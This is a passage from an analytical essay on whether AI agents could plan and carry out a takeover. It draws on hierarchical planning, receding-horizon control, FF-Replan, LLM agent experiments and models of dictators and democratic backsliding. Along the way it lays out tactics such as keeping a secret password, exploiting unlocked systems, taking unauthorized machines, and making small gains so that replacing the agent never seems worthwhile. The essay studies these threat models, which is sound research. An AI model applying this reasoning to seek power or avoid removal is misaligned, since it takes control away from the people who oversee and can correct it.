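Both calculations assume that the planner already has suitable coarse steps to choose from, that it can fill in the first coarse plan it finds, and that it can solve each part without considering the others.

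### Coarse plans, reusable skills and guarantees

Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS (1974) was the first system to build these hierarchies automatically, according to *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*. It treats some of each action's preconditions as details. It finds a plan that meets the other preconditions, then restores the details and adds actions to meet them. In the earlier model of a coup, a coarse plan might cover capturing the radio station and leave the transmitter's power supply for later.

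Ignoring a condition can only make a problem easier, so every plan that works also has a coarse version that works. The coarse search therefore never rules out a working plan, but it may accept a coarse plan that the planner can't complete once it has to meet the conditions it ignored.

Adding more levels of subgoals can reduce the search further. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* showed that, under certain assumptions, the search grows only linearly with the length of the plan instead of exponentially. Suppose that at every level the planner replaces each step with three more detailed ones, choosing each from ten options. A 27-step plan then takes 13,000 checks, and an 81-step plan takes 40,000. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* reports the same kind of reduction, but warns that the assumptions behind it would be difficult to guarantee in general.

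One of these assumptions is that longer plans have more levels. With only two levels, the number of checks still grows exponentially with the square root of the plan's length. A 100-step plan made of ten coarse steps, each with ten detailed steps, takes about 10^11 checks, or about two minutes on the same computer.

Reinforcement learning has a related idea called an option, which is a reusable action that takes many steps. An option for leaving a building specifies where the agent can start, what it does at each point and when it stops. The agent can plan with options as if each were a single action, so it doesn't have to work out how to open a door every time it plans a journey.

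Researchers later found a way to guarantee that some coarse plans will work. For each coarse step, the planner keeps two estimates of the situations the step could lead to. The cautious estimate includes only those the planner can definitely reach by choosing the right details, and the generous one includes all those it might reach. If the cautious estimate for a whole coarse plan includes the goal, the planner can commit to the plan before working out the details. If even the generous estimate leaves out the goal, the planner can discard the plan along with every way of carrying it out.

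### Coarse plans that hide an impossible detail

If a coarse plan turns out to be impossible, the planner must go back and try another. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang modelled this extra search by assuming a fixed probability that the planner can refine any given plan to the next level of detail.

Their formulas give the following results for the 81-step plan, if it has four levels, each plan has ten possible refinements at the next level, and at least one complete plan works.

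| Chance that the planner can refine a given plan | Expected checks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40,000 |
| 90% | 320,000 |
| 50% | 930,000 |
| 20% | 690,000 |
| 5% | 310,000 |

The search is hardest when the chance is in the middle of the range, because the planner often fills in several levels of detail before it finds that a plan can't work. If the chance is high, the planner encounters few bad plans. If it is low, most bad plans fail early.

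Checking 930,000 possibilities is still very little work compared with checking the 10^81 sequences in a flat search. If each plan had 100 possible refinements instead of ten, the figure at 50% would rise to about 69 million, which the computer could still finish in a tenth of a second. Impossible details therefore slow hierarchical planning, but it still needs far fewer checks than a flat search as long as the parts of the plan stay separate.

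Real planners did worse than this. In earlier experiments with ABSTRIPS and a similar program, Bacchus and Yang found that planning in levels helped only when the planner could refine most of its coarse plans. Otherwise it sometimes took longer than planning without levels.

### Subgoals that interfere

Interference between subgoals is a much bigger problem. Suppose the plotters cut the electricity to a district so that the ministry there can't call for help. If the radio station they plan to broadcast from is in the same district, they have also cut its power. Each step works by itself, but the planner has to plan them together.

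If r parts interfere and each has k steps with b options per step, solving them together takes on the order of b^(rk) checks. The table shows this estimate for the 30-step takeover with its six coarse steps.

| Coarse steps that interfere with one another | Checks | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 million | 2 milliseconds |
| Two | 10^10 | 10 seconds |
| Three | 10^15 | 12 days |
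| Four | 10^20 | 3,000 years |
| All six | 10^30 | 3 × 10^13 years |

Breaking a goal into subgoals saves nothing if every part interferes with every other. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* found that the program is built on the assumption that its details are independent of one another, and can slow a planner down when they aren't.

People do solve some puzzles whose parts interfere badly. Korf (1985) discusses the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, for which every known method has to undo subgoals it has already achieved. Someone who has put three pieces in place must disturb them to place the fourth. Korf searched for macro-operators, fixed sequences of moves that the solver treats as one action. A good sequence disturbs the finished pieces and then puts them back, so the solver no longer has to think about the interference.

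An agent may cope with subgoals that interfere with each other if it has already learned a skill for handling them. A Rubik's Cube is well suited to learning such skills because the solver can try a sequence, see that it fails and start again. Someone planning a coup can't do this.

### Where good subgoals come from

In a master's thesis on abstraction in planning, Fink called finding good abstractions a difficult problem. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) point out in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that an exhaustive search for the best subgoals takes more computation than solving the task without subgoals. They also call finding options a challenging problem in machine learning.

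But an agent doesn't need the best subgoals, and it can reuse good ones on many tasks. Knoblock developed an algorithm that automatically builds a hierarchy from the description of a problem, using a manageable amount of computation.

People seem to find useful subgoals without an exhaustive search. Correa and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to walk from work to a post office but doesn't know the way. A café they often visit might be a good subgoal if they know how to get there and can easily work out the rest of the route. Going via the café may add a few minutes to the walk, but it makes the planning easier. In their theory, the value of a set of subgoals is the quality of the resulting routes minus the time spent planning them, averaged over the journeys a person might have to make.

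The researchers tested the theory on 806 people, each of whom learned to move around one of 30 networks of eight locations. While moving, participants could see only the links from their current location. Afterwards, the researchers asked which location they would visit on the way from one place to another, and which they would set as a subgoal. The theory fitted the answers better than two rival theories of ideal subgoals, but a simple rule of choosing locations that lie on many of the shortest routes fitted them best. An agent can estimate which locations these are by keeping track of the places it passes through on good routes.

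Participants who chose subgoals more often also took shorter routes, but the correlation was modest (r = −0.29) and doesn't show that the subgoals caused the shorter routes. Subgoals also don't help every kind of search. In one simulation, an agent that wandered at random took longer to reach the goal when it had to pass through a halfway point, because it could no longer get there by other paths.

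### Experiments with language-model agents

A language model can list subgoals within seconds. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by running the same models in several ways. In one, the agent chose each action as it went, without declaring a plan. In another, it first wrote a plan, which it could follow or ignore. In a third, software made it divide the task into subgoals and gave each one to a separate worker. The table shows DeepSeek-V4's success rates.

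| Test | Tasks | No plan | Written plan | Enforced subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 134 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 84.0% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 204 | 45.5% | 47.2% | 53.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 500 | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 1,341 | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

Subgoals helped a great deal with the household tasks, somewhat with two of the other tests, and not at all with Mind2Web. Two other models also improved on the household tasks when the software enforced subgoals, one from 54% to 71% and the other from 11% to 60%.

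Writing a plan without enforcing it made little difference, partly because the agents often strayed from it. On the household tasks, the three models kept to plans of four or five steps 37% to 50% of the time, and to plans of six or seven steps 5% to 21% of the time.

Breaking a goal into subgoals wasn't always the best method. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 92% of the household tasks when it wrote several plans, tried each one and kept the result that looked best. This approach works only where a failed attempt has no lasting consequences.

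Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the plans for the household tasks. Its ratings hardly predicted which plans would succeed, with correlations no higher than 0.18. If a plan for tidying a simulated kitchen can look good and still fail, an agent has even less reason to trust a takeover plan just because it reads well.

Web tasks are a harder test of whether agents can keep track of a long goal. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of subgoals and had it check its progress against the list. Its success rate on 165 web tasks rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, and the share of attempts in which it got stuck repeating the same actions fell from 48% to 40%.

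They also trained a small model, Gemma3-12B, by rewarding it for progress towards each subgoal as well as for finishing the task. Its success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, but only part of this gain came from subgoals. Training on demonstrations had already raised the rate to 30.9%, and similar reinforcement learning without subgoals reached 35.1%, so the fairest estimate of the benefit from subgoals is about eight percentage points.

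A list of subgoals also works as a value estimate, because the agent can use it to judge how far it has got. The trained Gemma model succeeded 79% of the time when it completed every subgoal, but 40% of its successes came with some subgoals unfinished. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) likewise found that web agents succeeded more often the more of their subgoals they completed.

Good subgoals seem to matter most on the longest tasks. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) tested planners in simulated environments. On the longest tasks, the main limit appeared to be the quality of the subgoals, more than the method of planning between them.

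Where actions have well-defined effects, an agent may not have to reconsider its plan often. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes an experiment in which agents looked up and processed data. Those that made a complete plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as those that reasoned afresh before every action, and used a third to a half as many tokens.

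Many of these models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the differences between methods are more informative than the success rates. The tests also don't include anyone working against the agent. A website may be confusing, but nobody changes its pages to stop the agent from finding the right one.

### Gaining control of an institution

An agent that wants control of a company might plan to raise money, buy shares, win over other large shareholders and elect a new board. These subgoals are familiar from written accounts, so the effort needed to find good subgoals is a weak objection here.

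A more serious problem is that a step in the coarse plan may be impossible to carry out. "Win over the largest shareholder" takes one line to write, but the shareholder may refuse to sell or cooperate at any price. In Bacchus and Yang's model, a failed refinement only wastes computation, whereas a real agent may have to ask the shareholder, which could reveal the plan.

They also found that planning usually takes less work if the planner first settles the details most likely to fail. For a takeover, these may be the most dangerous details to investigate. Someone planning a coup would save a lot of effort by finding out early whether the army would stay in its barracks, but asking the wrong officer could end the plot.

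Guaranteed coarse plans don't solve this problem. They work when the planner itself will choose the remaining details, as when an agent that needs computing power can pick any of several suppliers. But the shareholder makes their own choice, so the agent's cautious estimate wouldn't include winning them over, even though its generous estimate would. The agent would therefore have no guarantee.

How much the subgoals interfere depends on the kind of power the agent wants and how it tries to get it. Money helps with nearly every later step and seldom gets in the way. A plan made mostly of such gains is close to the easy case in Bylander's analysis, where actions only make useful conditions true. In a secret plot, by contrast, nearly every step could expose the plot, which would make all the other steps harder, so the planner can't treat any of them separately. An open bid for a company would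 be easier to divide into parts than a secret coup, although buying shares could still push up the price and encourage existing managers to resist.

Hierarchy therefore defeats the argument from depth if that argument rests only on the number of steps. An agent with familiar subgoals could search for a very long plan in moments if the plan's parts were mostly separate. The argument still holds for plans with several parts that interfere with each other, and extra computing power helps with these only up to a point. In the 30-step example, a computer a thousand times as fast would cut the search from 12 days to 17 minutes if three parts interfered, but it would still need three years if four did. Dividing the problem also doesn't make other people easier to predict, so the doubts about foresight remain.

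The agent could put off some of the planning by starting on the first coarse step and filling in the later ones after it has seen how people react. It would then have fewer possibilities to consider in advance. But by the time it finds out that a later step is impossible, it might already have spent its money and made its intentions obvious.

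## Whether repeated short-range planning can replace a full plan

An agent that keeps putting off the later parts of its plan might never need a full plan at all. In receding-horizon replanning, it looks a few steps ahead, acts once, then plans again from its new situation:

1. Observe the current situation.
2. List every sequence of the next H actions and predict where each one leads.
3. Score each sequence by its gains and losses along the way, plus a value estimate for the situation at the end.
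4. Take the first action of the best sequence and discard the rest.
5. Start again.

With ten options at each step and a planning horizon of three steps (H = 3), the agent checks 1,000 sequences in each round. Thirty rounds take 30,000 checks, compared with 10^30 for a full 30-step plan. The table shows how computing time grows with H at a billion checks per second.

| Steps ahead (H) | Checks over thirty rounds | Time |
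|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 | 30 microseconds |
| 6 | 30 million | 0.03 seconds |
| 9 | 30 billion | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 3 × 10^13 | 8 hours |
| 15 | 3 × 10^16 | 1 year |

Repeated short-range planning is also less likely to succeed than a full search. Suppose only one of the 10^30 sequences succeeds, and nothing along the way shows whether the agent is on it. With H = 3, the agent can't see the goal until it is three steps away, so it has to guess the first 27 steps and has one chance in 10^27 of getting them all right. Short-range planning works only if the agent gets earlier signs of progress, either from gains within its horizon or from its value estimate.

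### Control engineering and game programs

Engineers call this method model predictive control. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to the 1960s and 1970s, and the name to work on controlling chemical processes. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, list robotics, energy systems and autonomous driving among its current uses. A heating controller, for example, might plan the next six hours of heating, carry out the first ten minutes, measure the temperature and plan again, so it never needs a plan for the whole winter.

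In theory, the agent may need to look only one step ahead. Let V be the highest total reward it could still earn from a given situation. If the results of actions are predictable, the agent chooses perfectly by picking the action with the highest value of

```
immediate reward + V(next situation)
```

An agent that knew V exactly would therefore need to plan only one step ahead (H = 1). But computing V exactly requires solving the whole problem, so the difficulty moves from the search to the value estimate.

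Bertsekas writes that the game program AlphaZero has a very similar design. It searches through moves and countermoves, then scores the positions it reaches with a neural network trained on games the program played against itself. The network can also suggest a move instantly, but these moves are too inaccurate to play directly. Looking ahead makes up for some of the network's errors. Bertsekas reports that long lookahead is currently believed to contribute most to the success of such chess programs.

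An AI agent gets far more practice at ordinary work than at takeovers, so its value estimate would probably guide it towards familiar resources much more reliably than towards decisive power.

Control theorists have proved that short-range planning can perform well under some conditions. *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizons* (2012) derives a formula for how far ahead a controller must plan to guarantee a chosen level of performance, even if it doesn't estimate the value of what comes after the plan ends. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) study a controller that also scores a further stretch of the future and gives that stretch extra weight. If the weight is large enough, the controller reaches its target from any starting point that allows it to get near the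 target within its planning horizon.

That is little comfort to an agent with H = 3, a goal 30 steps away and people trying to stop it.

### What a three-step planner buys

Suppose an asset costs 1 unit and returns 0.5 at the end of every step. An agent with H = 3 expects to receive 1.5 within its horizon, a net gain of 0.5, so it buys the asset. A second asset also costs 1 but returns 5 after five steps. The second asset is a much better purchase, but it returns nothing within three steps, so the agent declines it.

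A value estimate can change the second decision. At the end of the agent's horizon, the payment of 5 is two steps away. The agent will buy the asset if it estimates that owning it at that point is worth more than 1, a fifth of its true value. Even a very rough estimate can therefore make up for a short horizon.

Without an estimate, the agent buys any asset that returns more than it costs within three steps. An asset that costs c and returns r per step qualifies if 3r is greater than c. One that costs 1 and returns 0.3 per step does not qualify, though it would return 9 over thirty steps. An agent with H = 4 would buy it.

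Many small gains in power easily pass the test. The archive agent recoups the effort of getting a second machine within hours, and the supply agent recoups the effort of getting access to the database within days.

A short-range planner can also finish long projects that it would never start. If it inherits the second asset two steps after someone else bought it, the payment is only three steps away, so the agent will keep the asset. Similarly, an agent that takes over a nearly complete application for wider system access may see the benefit of finishing it.

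An agent with a short planning horizon overlooks later losses as well as later benefits. Suppose it takes a machine without permission, and an audit ten steps later will get it shut down. With H = 3, the agent counts the extra computing power but not the audit. The argument for restraint assumed that an agent weighs what it could lose, so it gives less reason to expect restraint from an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead to see the loss. Such an agent is unlikely to carry out a long plot, but it may be more likely to make small, reckless grabs for resources.

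### FF-Replan and problems with dead ends

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a simple program that won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, where actions had uncertain results. The program made a complete plan by assuming that every action would have its most likely result. It followed the plan until something unexpected happened, then made a new one.

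Yoon and colleagues later tested a version that planned as if it could choose which of the possible results each action would have. They hadn't entered it in the 2006 competition, but it outperformed every entrant. It had the highest success rate on five of the nine kinds of problem and the second highest on the other four.

FF-Replan plans all the way to the goal, so it isn't a short-range planner. Its success shows that an agent can often manage without working out a response to every possible event in advance, but is weaker evidence that an agent can ignore everything more than a few steps away.

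FF-Replan did badly when a mistake could be permanent. In one problem from 2004, a driver could choose between a route with spare tyres and one without. A flat tyre with no spare ended the journey. FF-Replan reached the destination in 7 of 30 attempts, while another planner succeeded in all 30. Yoon and colleagues attribute FF-Replan's strong competition results partly to the problems used, most of which were easier than problems with uncertain outcomes can be.

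Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when this kind of planner loses crucial information. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions:

- There is more than one path to the goal.
- The agent's choices affect which path it takes.
- Some choices carry a higher risk of a dead end than others, and the agent can reduce this risk while still having a chance of reaching the goal.

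Their example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, or climb down with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely result expects the climb to succeed and prefers it because it takes fewer steps, but replanning can't correct that choice after a fatal fall.

Takeover attempts probably meet all three conditions. An agent might have several routes to power, some with a higher risk of discovery and shutdown.

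Replanning can work better when the planner looks ahead and accounts for probabilities. Yoon and colleagues tried a version that simulated each available action several times, using FF-Replan to choose later actions. This version did significantly better than FF-Replan alone on a problem where blocks could explode and destroy what they landed on.

Trevizan and Veloso (2012), in *Short-Sighted Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, tested a planner that comes closer to receding-horizon replanning. It considers only situations it could reach within a set number of actions, and estimates the value of those at that limit. The best overall setting was three actions, which did at least as well as FF-Replan on 81.7% of the problems.

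A poor value estimate can make short-range planning work worse than having no estimate. On a harder family of tyre problems, the best setting was planning eight actions ahead without a value estimate, because the available estimates favoured the shortest route, where the risk of getting stranded grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

Trevizan and Veloso also proved that the planner's estimates improve with repeated attempts until its choices are the best possible. But the proof assumes the planner can reach the goal from every situation, so it doesn't cover problems with dead ends, such as shutdown after a failed takeover.

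### What short-range planning misses

An agent with a short horizon will refuse early sacrifices that pay off only later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, proved how large the loss can be. Suppose a task has T steps, the largest reward at any step is R, and the agent looks H steps ahead with no value estimate. In some tasks, the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible total by at least

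```
R × (T − 1)/(H + 1), with the fraction rounded down
```

For a 30-step task and H = 3, that is seven times the largest reward. Looking seven steps ahead reduces it to three times. These are worst cases, in which the important rewards always lie just beyond the agent's horizon.

An agent that plans only a few steps ahead notices some dead ends too late to avoid them. Suppose it borrows money from a lender who can seize all its assets if it hasn't repaid the loan after six steps. With H = 3, it doesn't consider the deadline when it takes the loan. By the time the deadline is within three steps, it may have spent the money on something it can't sell.

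Secrecy is difficult because it often means giving something up now for a benefit much later. Suppose an agent has secretly obtained a password. Using it now is worth 1 but gives the secret away, while saving it for step 30 is worth 20. An agent with H = 3 and no value estimate uses the password immediately.

An agent with a good value estimate would judge that it should wait, but it reconsiders at every step. If it has a 5% chance of wrongly using the password each time, it has only a 21% chance of keeping the secret for 30 steps. A fixed rule, such as never using the password before a certain date, would be more reliable. The agent would need enough foresight to adopt the rule, unless it had learned to follow one like it in training.

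A short-range planner also overlooks moves that are worthwhile only in combination. Suppose an agent plotting to seize power must capture a radio station, an airport, a barracks and a ministry, one per move. Each capture lowers its score by 1, and holding all four adds 20. With H = 3, the agent sees only losses, but with H = 4 it sees a net gain of 16.

An agent with four copies might make all four moves in one step, so a horizon of one step would cover the whole combination. But if each copy has ten options, the agent has 10,000 combinations to check. Coarse steps can also extend the horizon. If one step is "win a majority on the board", three steps may cover several years, provided the agent can tell which subgoals it could carry out.

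### Experiments with language-model agents

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested short-range planning in language-model agents. Their method, FLARE, simulates possible futures three steps ahead and has a language model compare them. The agent then takes one action and repeats the process. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks that Oota and colleagues also used.

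| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Choosing one action at a time | 61.3% |
| Searching ahead, then committing to the whole plan | 73.5% |
| Searching ahead and replanning after each action | 77.8% |

Most of the improvement came with searching ahead. FLARE added about four more percentage points, some of which may have come from other differences between the two search methods.

The researchers also set traps in questions that required an agent to follow a chain of linked facts. A trap was a first step that looked good by itself but led to a poor result. Agents that chose one step at a time took the trap 55.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for those using FLARE. Agents that kept several possible sequences without looking further ahead took it even more often, 71.9% of the time.

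Agents using FLARE also recovered from their first error more often, 29.7% of the time compared with 5.4% for agents that chose one step at a time. But when the researchers forced agents into a trap at the first step, every method failed.

These experiments used models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current ones. The tasks also had no opponent, and they gave the planner a way to simulate and score possible futures, which an agent planning to take power would lack.

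### Partial plans and opportunism

Replanning after every action isn't always best. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often language-model agents made a new plan while playing Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and while searching for a target in a partly hidden network. The agents did best when they planned at intervals, and worse when they planned before every action or never planned.

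In the network search, the agents that planned at every step turned back the most. The researchers suggest that these agents kept changing their plans, and therefore count this instability as a drawback of planning, along with computation and delay.

The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide when to plan. It scored 0.387 in Crafter and produced 85% fewer tokens than an untrained model with nearly nine times as many parameters, which scored 0.379. After reinforcement learning, the small model abandoned 41% of its plans to make new ones and completed 20%. Detailed plans tend to go out of date faster than general ones, and a surprise can make either kind obsolete.

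The trained agent could also follow plans that people wrote for it. With these plans, it completed the game by collecting diamonds, which no agent managed on its own. An agent may therefore be able to carry out a longer plan than it could devise, if a person or another system supplies it.

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a similar account of human planning in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People's plans are usually partial. Someone may decide to visit a friend next month without deciding how to get there. The decision still guides their later thinking, leading them to look for a way to travel and avoid conflicting appointments. People also don't usually reconsider such decisions without a reason, so they don't have to work everything out again each day.

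People also change their plans when they notice an opportunity. In *A Cognitive Model of Planning* (1979), the psychologists Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth asked people to think aloud while planning a day of errands in an imaginary town. The planners sometimes revised the outline of the whole day after noticing a detail, such as two shops being close together, instead of working steadily from the outline down to the details. The Hayes-Roths called this opportunistic planning.

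Opportunism can make up for poor predictions. Suppose an administrator has a 5% chance of leaving a system unlocked at each step. A plan that relies on this happening at step 12 works only 5% of the time. An agent that can use the opening whenever it appears has a 79% chance of getting at least one in thirty steps. The agent has to recognise the opening and be ready to use it, but it doesn't need to know when it will come. Some people who seized power also relied on openings they hadn't predicted.

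An agent that keeps money in reserve for a future opportunity gives up whatever it could have bought. If the agent plans only three steps ahead, the opportunity may be too distant or too unlikely to justify this. To be ready for such opportunities, it therefore needs either a value estimate that includes unused resources or resources that already help with its current work.

### Which kinds of power a short-range planner can reach

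For a short-range planner, the total length of a path to power matters less than its longest stretch without a net gain. An agent with H = 3 can follow a path of any length if it never has to wait more than three steps for a net gain. If it has to wait nine steps, it needs H = 9, and the computer in the table can still plan that far ahead in 30 seconds. If there is no net gain until step 30, the agent needs a full plan or a very good value estimate.

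Different kinds of power have very different paths:

| Kind of power | Early steps | When they pay |
|---|---|---|
| Money from trade | Sell a service and buy better tools | Usually soon |
| Computing power | Rent more machines for work already waiting | Often within hours or days |
| Access to systems | Ask for permissions that speed up current work | Often within days |
| Trust | Do reliable work for people who can give it more responsibility | Each job may pay, but greater responsibility comes later |
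| Control of a company | Buy shares and win over other owners | Shares may pay dividends, but control usually needs a large holding |
| Control of a state through a secret coup | Recruit officers and hide the plot | Mostly at the end, if it succeeds |

An agent may start down a path where every step brings a reward and then leave it. A planner that looks three steps ahead chooses whatever gives the highest total reward over those steps, so it won't buy another machine if spending the money elsewhere returns more in that time. It may also stop buying machines because it has no more work for them. Such an agent collects power only while doing so is the best short-term choice, unless its value estimate includes a bonus for power.

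Other people can also make a rewarding path unrewarding. A company may readily grant an agent's first requests for access but require a long review before granting the next. If the review takes ten steps, each with a negative reward, an agent with H = 3 will stop there.

The agent's gains can shorten such gaps. A small company might need years of saving and negotiation to acquire a rival, while a rich one can buy it in a single deal. Similarly, once an agent has enough money or enough copies of itself, it might need only one or two steps to cross a gap that would have stopped it earlier.

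## Whether small gains add up to decisive power

An agent that uses each gain to reach the next may still end up far from decisive power. It may stop wanting more, or people may take back what it has. Arguments about power-seeking often skip over this by running together three claims, which Thorstad separates:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, across a wide range of goals and situations.
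- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Most people pursue money, as Goal Pursuit would predict. Thorstad points out that very few seek total and permanent control over humanity, partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most find the idea unappealing.

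Thorstad argues that an agent's values could lead it from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit only if they were severely misaligned. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To disempower humanity, it would have to care far too little about the harm, or value something else so highly that the harm seemed worth it. Thorstad doubts that training errors will produce misalignment this severe, because the known examples are much milder and many involve very simple systems. In one example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

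Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. But this is weak evidence about how a model would behave during a long task in which no single step looks outrageous.

Repeated small gains could have the same result without such extreme values. The supply agent wanted a budget so that its orders would go through faster, and it might want a slightly larger one every month for the same reason. It would never have to want control over humanity, but it would have to keep wanting more, and people would have to keep allowing it.

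### How gains could build on one another

Decisive power depends on how many resources an agent has compared with everyone else, so growth alone isn't enough. Suppose an agent owns 0.1% of the world's computing power. If its holdings grow by 10% a year, like everyone else's, it will have 17 times as much after 30 years but still only 0.1% of the total. If its holdings grow by 30% a year while everyone else's grow by 10%, it will own half of the total after about 41 years.

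To keep growing faster than everyone else, the agent probably needs returns that rise with its resources. A larger agent might get lower prices or pay for research that its rivals can't afford. If its advantage disappeared once it owned 5% of the total, it would reach that level after about 24 years and then stay there.

The agent's steps may also be too small for anyone to resist. Suppose each new permission exposes a company to an expected loss of $1,000, and replacing the agent would cost $3,500. A manager who judges each request separately never has a reason to replace the agent. One who adds up the losses would replace it after the fourth permission. But if the company relies on the agent more with each permission, the cost of replacing it rises. If that cost rises by $1,000 each time, replacing the agent is never worthwhile, even for a manager who adds up the losses.

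Small steps can also make it harder for opponents to agree that there is a problem. Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied sixteen countries where elected rulers weakened democracy and concluded in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* that incremental abuses of power "divide and disorient oppositions".

### Dictators who gain power in secret

Small gains matter most if they eventually make an agent impossible to remove. In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, Svolik (2009) modelled how a dictator might reach that position. In the model, the dictator shares power with a ruling coalition, which might include generals and party leaders. Each side has to back its influence with a credible threat of violence.

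The dictator can use the position to take power from the allies, for example by giving key posts to loyal officers. The allies can try to prevent this by threatening a coup. But they can't see everything the dictator does, so they have to decide whether to act on imperfect evidence. A coup might also fail, and it becomes more likely to fail as the dictator gains power.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these assumptions work together. An ally's position is worth 1 if the dictator is sharing power honestly, and 0.4 if the dictator is secretly taking more. A successful coup is worth 0.9 to the ally, and a failed one is worth 0.

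| Chance that a coup would succeed | How sure the ally must be that the dictator is taking power |
|---|---|
| 90% | 32% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 40% | Would not act even if certain |

While the dictator is weak, the allies will attempt a coup on moderate suspicion, so they may overthrow a dictator who has done nothing wrong. Their readiness to act gives the dictator a strong reason for restraint. Each unnoticed step toward more power makes a coup less likely to succeed, so the allies need stronger evidence before they attempt one. Once a coup's chance of success falls below 44%, they tolerate the dictator whatever they learn.

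Svolik's model has two outcomes. In a contested dictatorship, the dictator's allies can still credibly threaten a coup. In an established dictatorship, the dictator has gained so much power that they no longer can. A dictator can get from the first to the second without planning a final confrontation, but every step risks a coup that might succeed.

The people who run an AI agent may be in a better position than the allies in the example, because they don't usually risk their lives by trying to switch it off. If a failed attempt left the allies no worse off than doing nothing, they would always act once they were certain. The point of no return therefore depends on how much people would lose by trying and failing to remove the agent, as well as on how powerful the agent has become.

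### Voters who see each step and allow it

An agent may not need to hide its gains. In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) asked how people can lose a democracy through a series of steps that they don't resist in time. The voters in the paper's model know what is happening, although people often describe this process as stealthy.

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which an elected leader chooses in each period whether to tilt the system, for instance by changing electoral laws. Each time the leader does so, they become more likely to stay in office even if voters withdraw their support. This advantage starts at zero and never shrinks. If each step halved the voters' chance of removing the leader, five steps would reduce it from 100% to about 3%.

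The voters value democracy only because elections let them switch to a leader whose policies are closer to their own views. The challenger in each period either shares the voters' views exactly or is an extremist they like less than the current leader. If the leader tilts the system while the challenger is an extremist, voters have to choose between better policy now and the power to replace the leader later.

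In the model, the voters' loss from a policy is the square of its distance from their own views. They lose 0.09 per period under a leader 0.3 away and 1 under an extremist 1 away. Replacing the leader with the extremist to protect democracy therefore increases their loss by 0.91 now. It preserves the chance to avoid a loss of only 0.09 in any later period when they could have a challenger who agrees with them, so it makes sense for them to let the leader stay. If the leader is 0.9 away, replacement increases their loss by only 0.19 now and preserves the chance to avoid a loss of 0.81 in each such period.

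Very popular leaders repeatedly tilt the system in their own favor with the voters' consent. Very unpopular leaders also tilt it repeatedly, because they have little hope of staying in office otherwise. Voters expect this and oppose them whoever the challenger is, so these leaders gain nothing from restraint. When a leader's popularity is between these extremes, voters are willing to punish the leader for tilting the system, and the threat is enough to prevent it. Luo and Przeworski add that democracy lasts only if citizens still allow more appealing leaders some security in office.

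A very useful AI agent may be in a position similar to the popular leader's. A company might know that its agent is becoming harder to replace and still keep it, because every alternative is worse today. Better monitoring wouldn't help much here, but a good replacement would.

One concession can also make the next one easier. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by William Howell and colleagues in which a court or legislature could block a leader's bid for more authority. The court or legislature allows a small increase because it might agree with the leader in a future emergency. It then allows a further increase once the leader has the first.

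### What could stop the gains

An agent may stop acquiring resources because it has little use for more. Suppose a job takes six hours on one machine, three on two and two on three. If getting permission for each extra machine takes half an hour, a third is worth requesting because it saves an hour, but a fifth would save only 18 minutes. The limit on useful machines is higher for larger jobs. An agent told to make as much money as possible may never reach a limit, though its returns may fall as it uses up its best opportunities.

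Rivals may also be growing in the same way. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Gretchen Helmke and colleagues in which two parties can each tilt elections while in office. Neither does so as long as the other holds back, but if one starts, both continue forever. The threat of retaliation prevents abuse only if both parties have a similar and fairly small ability to tilt elections.

To see why similar ability matters, suppose either party could raise its chance of staying in office at each election from 50% to 60%. If both did so, each would still hold office half of the time in the long run. If one could reach 90% and the other only 55%, the stronger party would hold office 82% of the time, so it would have much less to fear from a contest. AI agents of similar ability might similarly restrain one another, but an agent far more capable than the rest would have little reason to restrain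 itself.

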